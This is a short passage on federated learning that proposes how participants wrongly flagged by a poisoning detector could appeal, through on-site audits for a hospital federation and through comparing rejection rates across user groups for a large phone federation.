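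Such a review could work without revealing the detector's scores. An outside auditor could visit the hospital, compare a sample of scans with their recorded diagnoses, and watch the hospital train on its data. If the data were sound and the update resembled the ones the server had rejected, the hospital would have a strong defence. The auditor would tell the hospital only whether its appeal had succeeded. An attacker who appealed would have to open its data and computers to inspection, so appeals should attract honest hospitals more than malicious ones. The inspection might also uncover an intruder in the systems of a hospital that believed itself innocent.

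A federation of 20 hospitals could arrange a few such visits, but they would be impractical for one with a million phones. The operator of the phone federation could instead drop suspicious updates without accusing anyone and compare rejection rates between groups, such as users with different language settings. If the detector rejected one group's updates far more often than others', the operator could test it on similar data and correct it without identifying any user.
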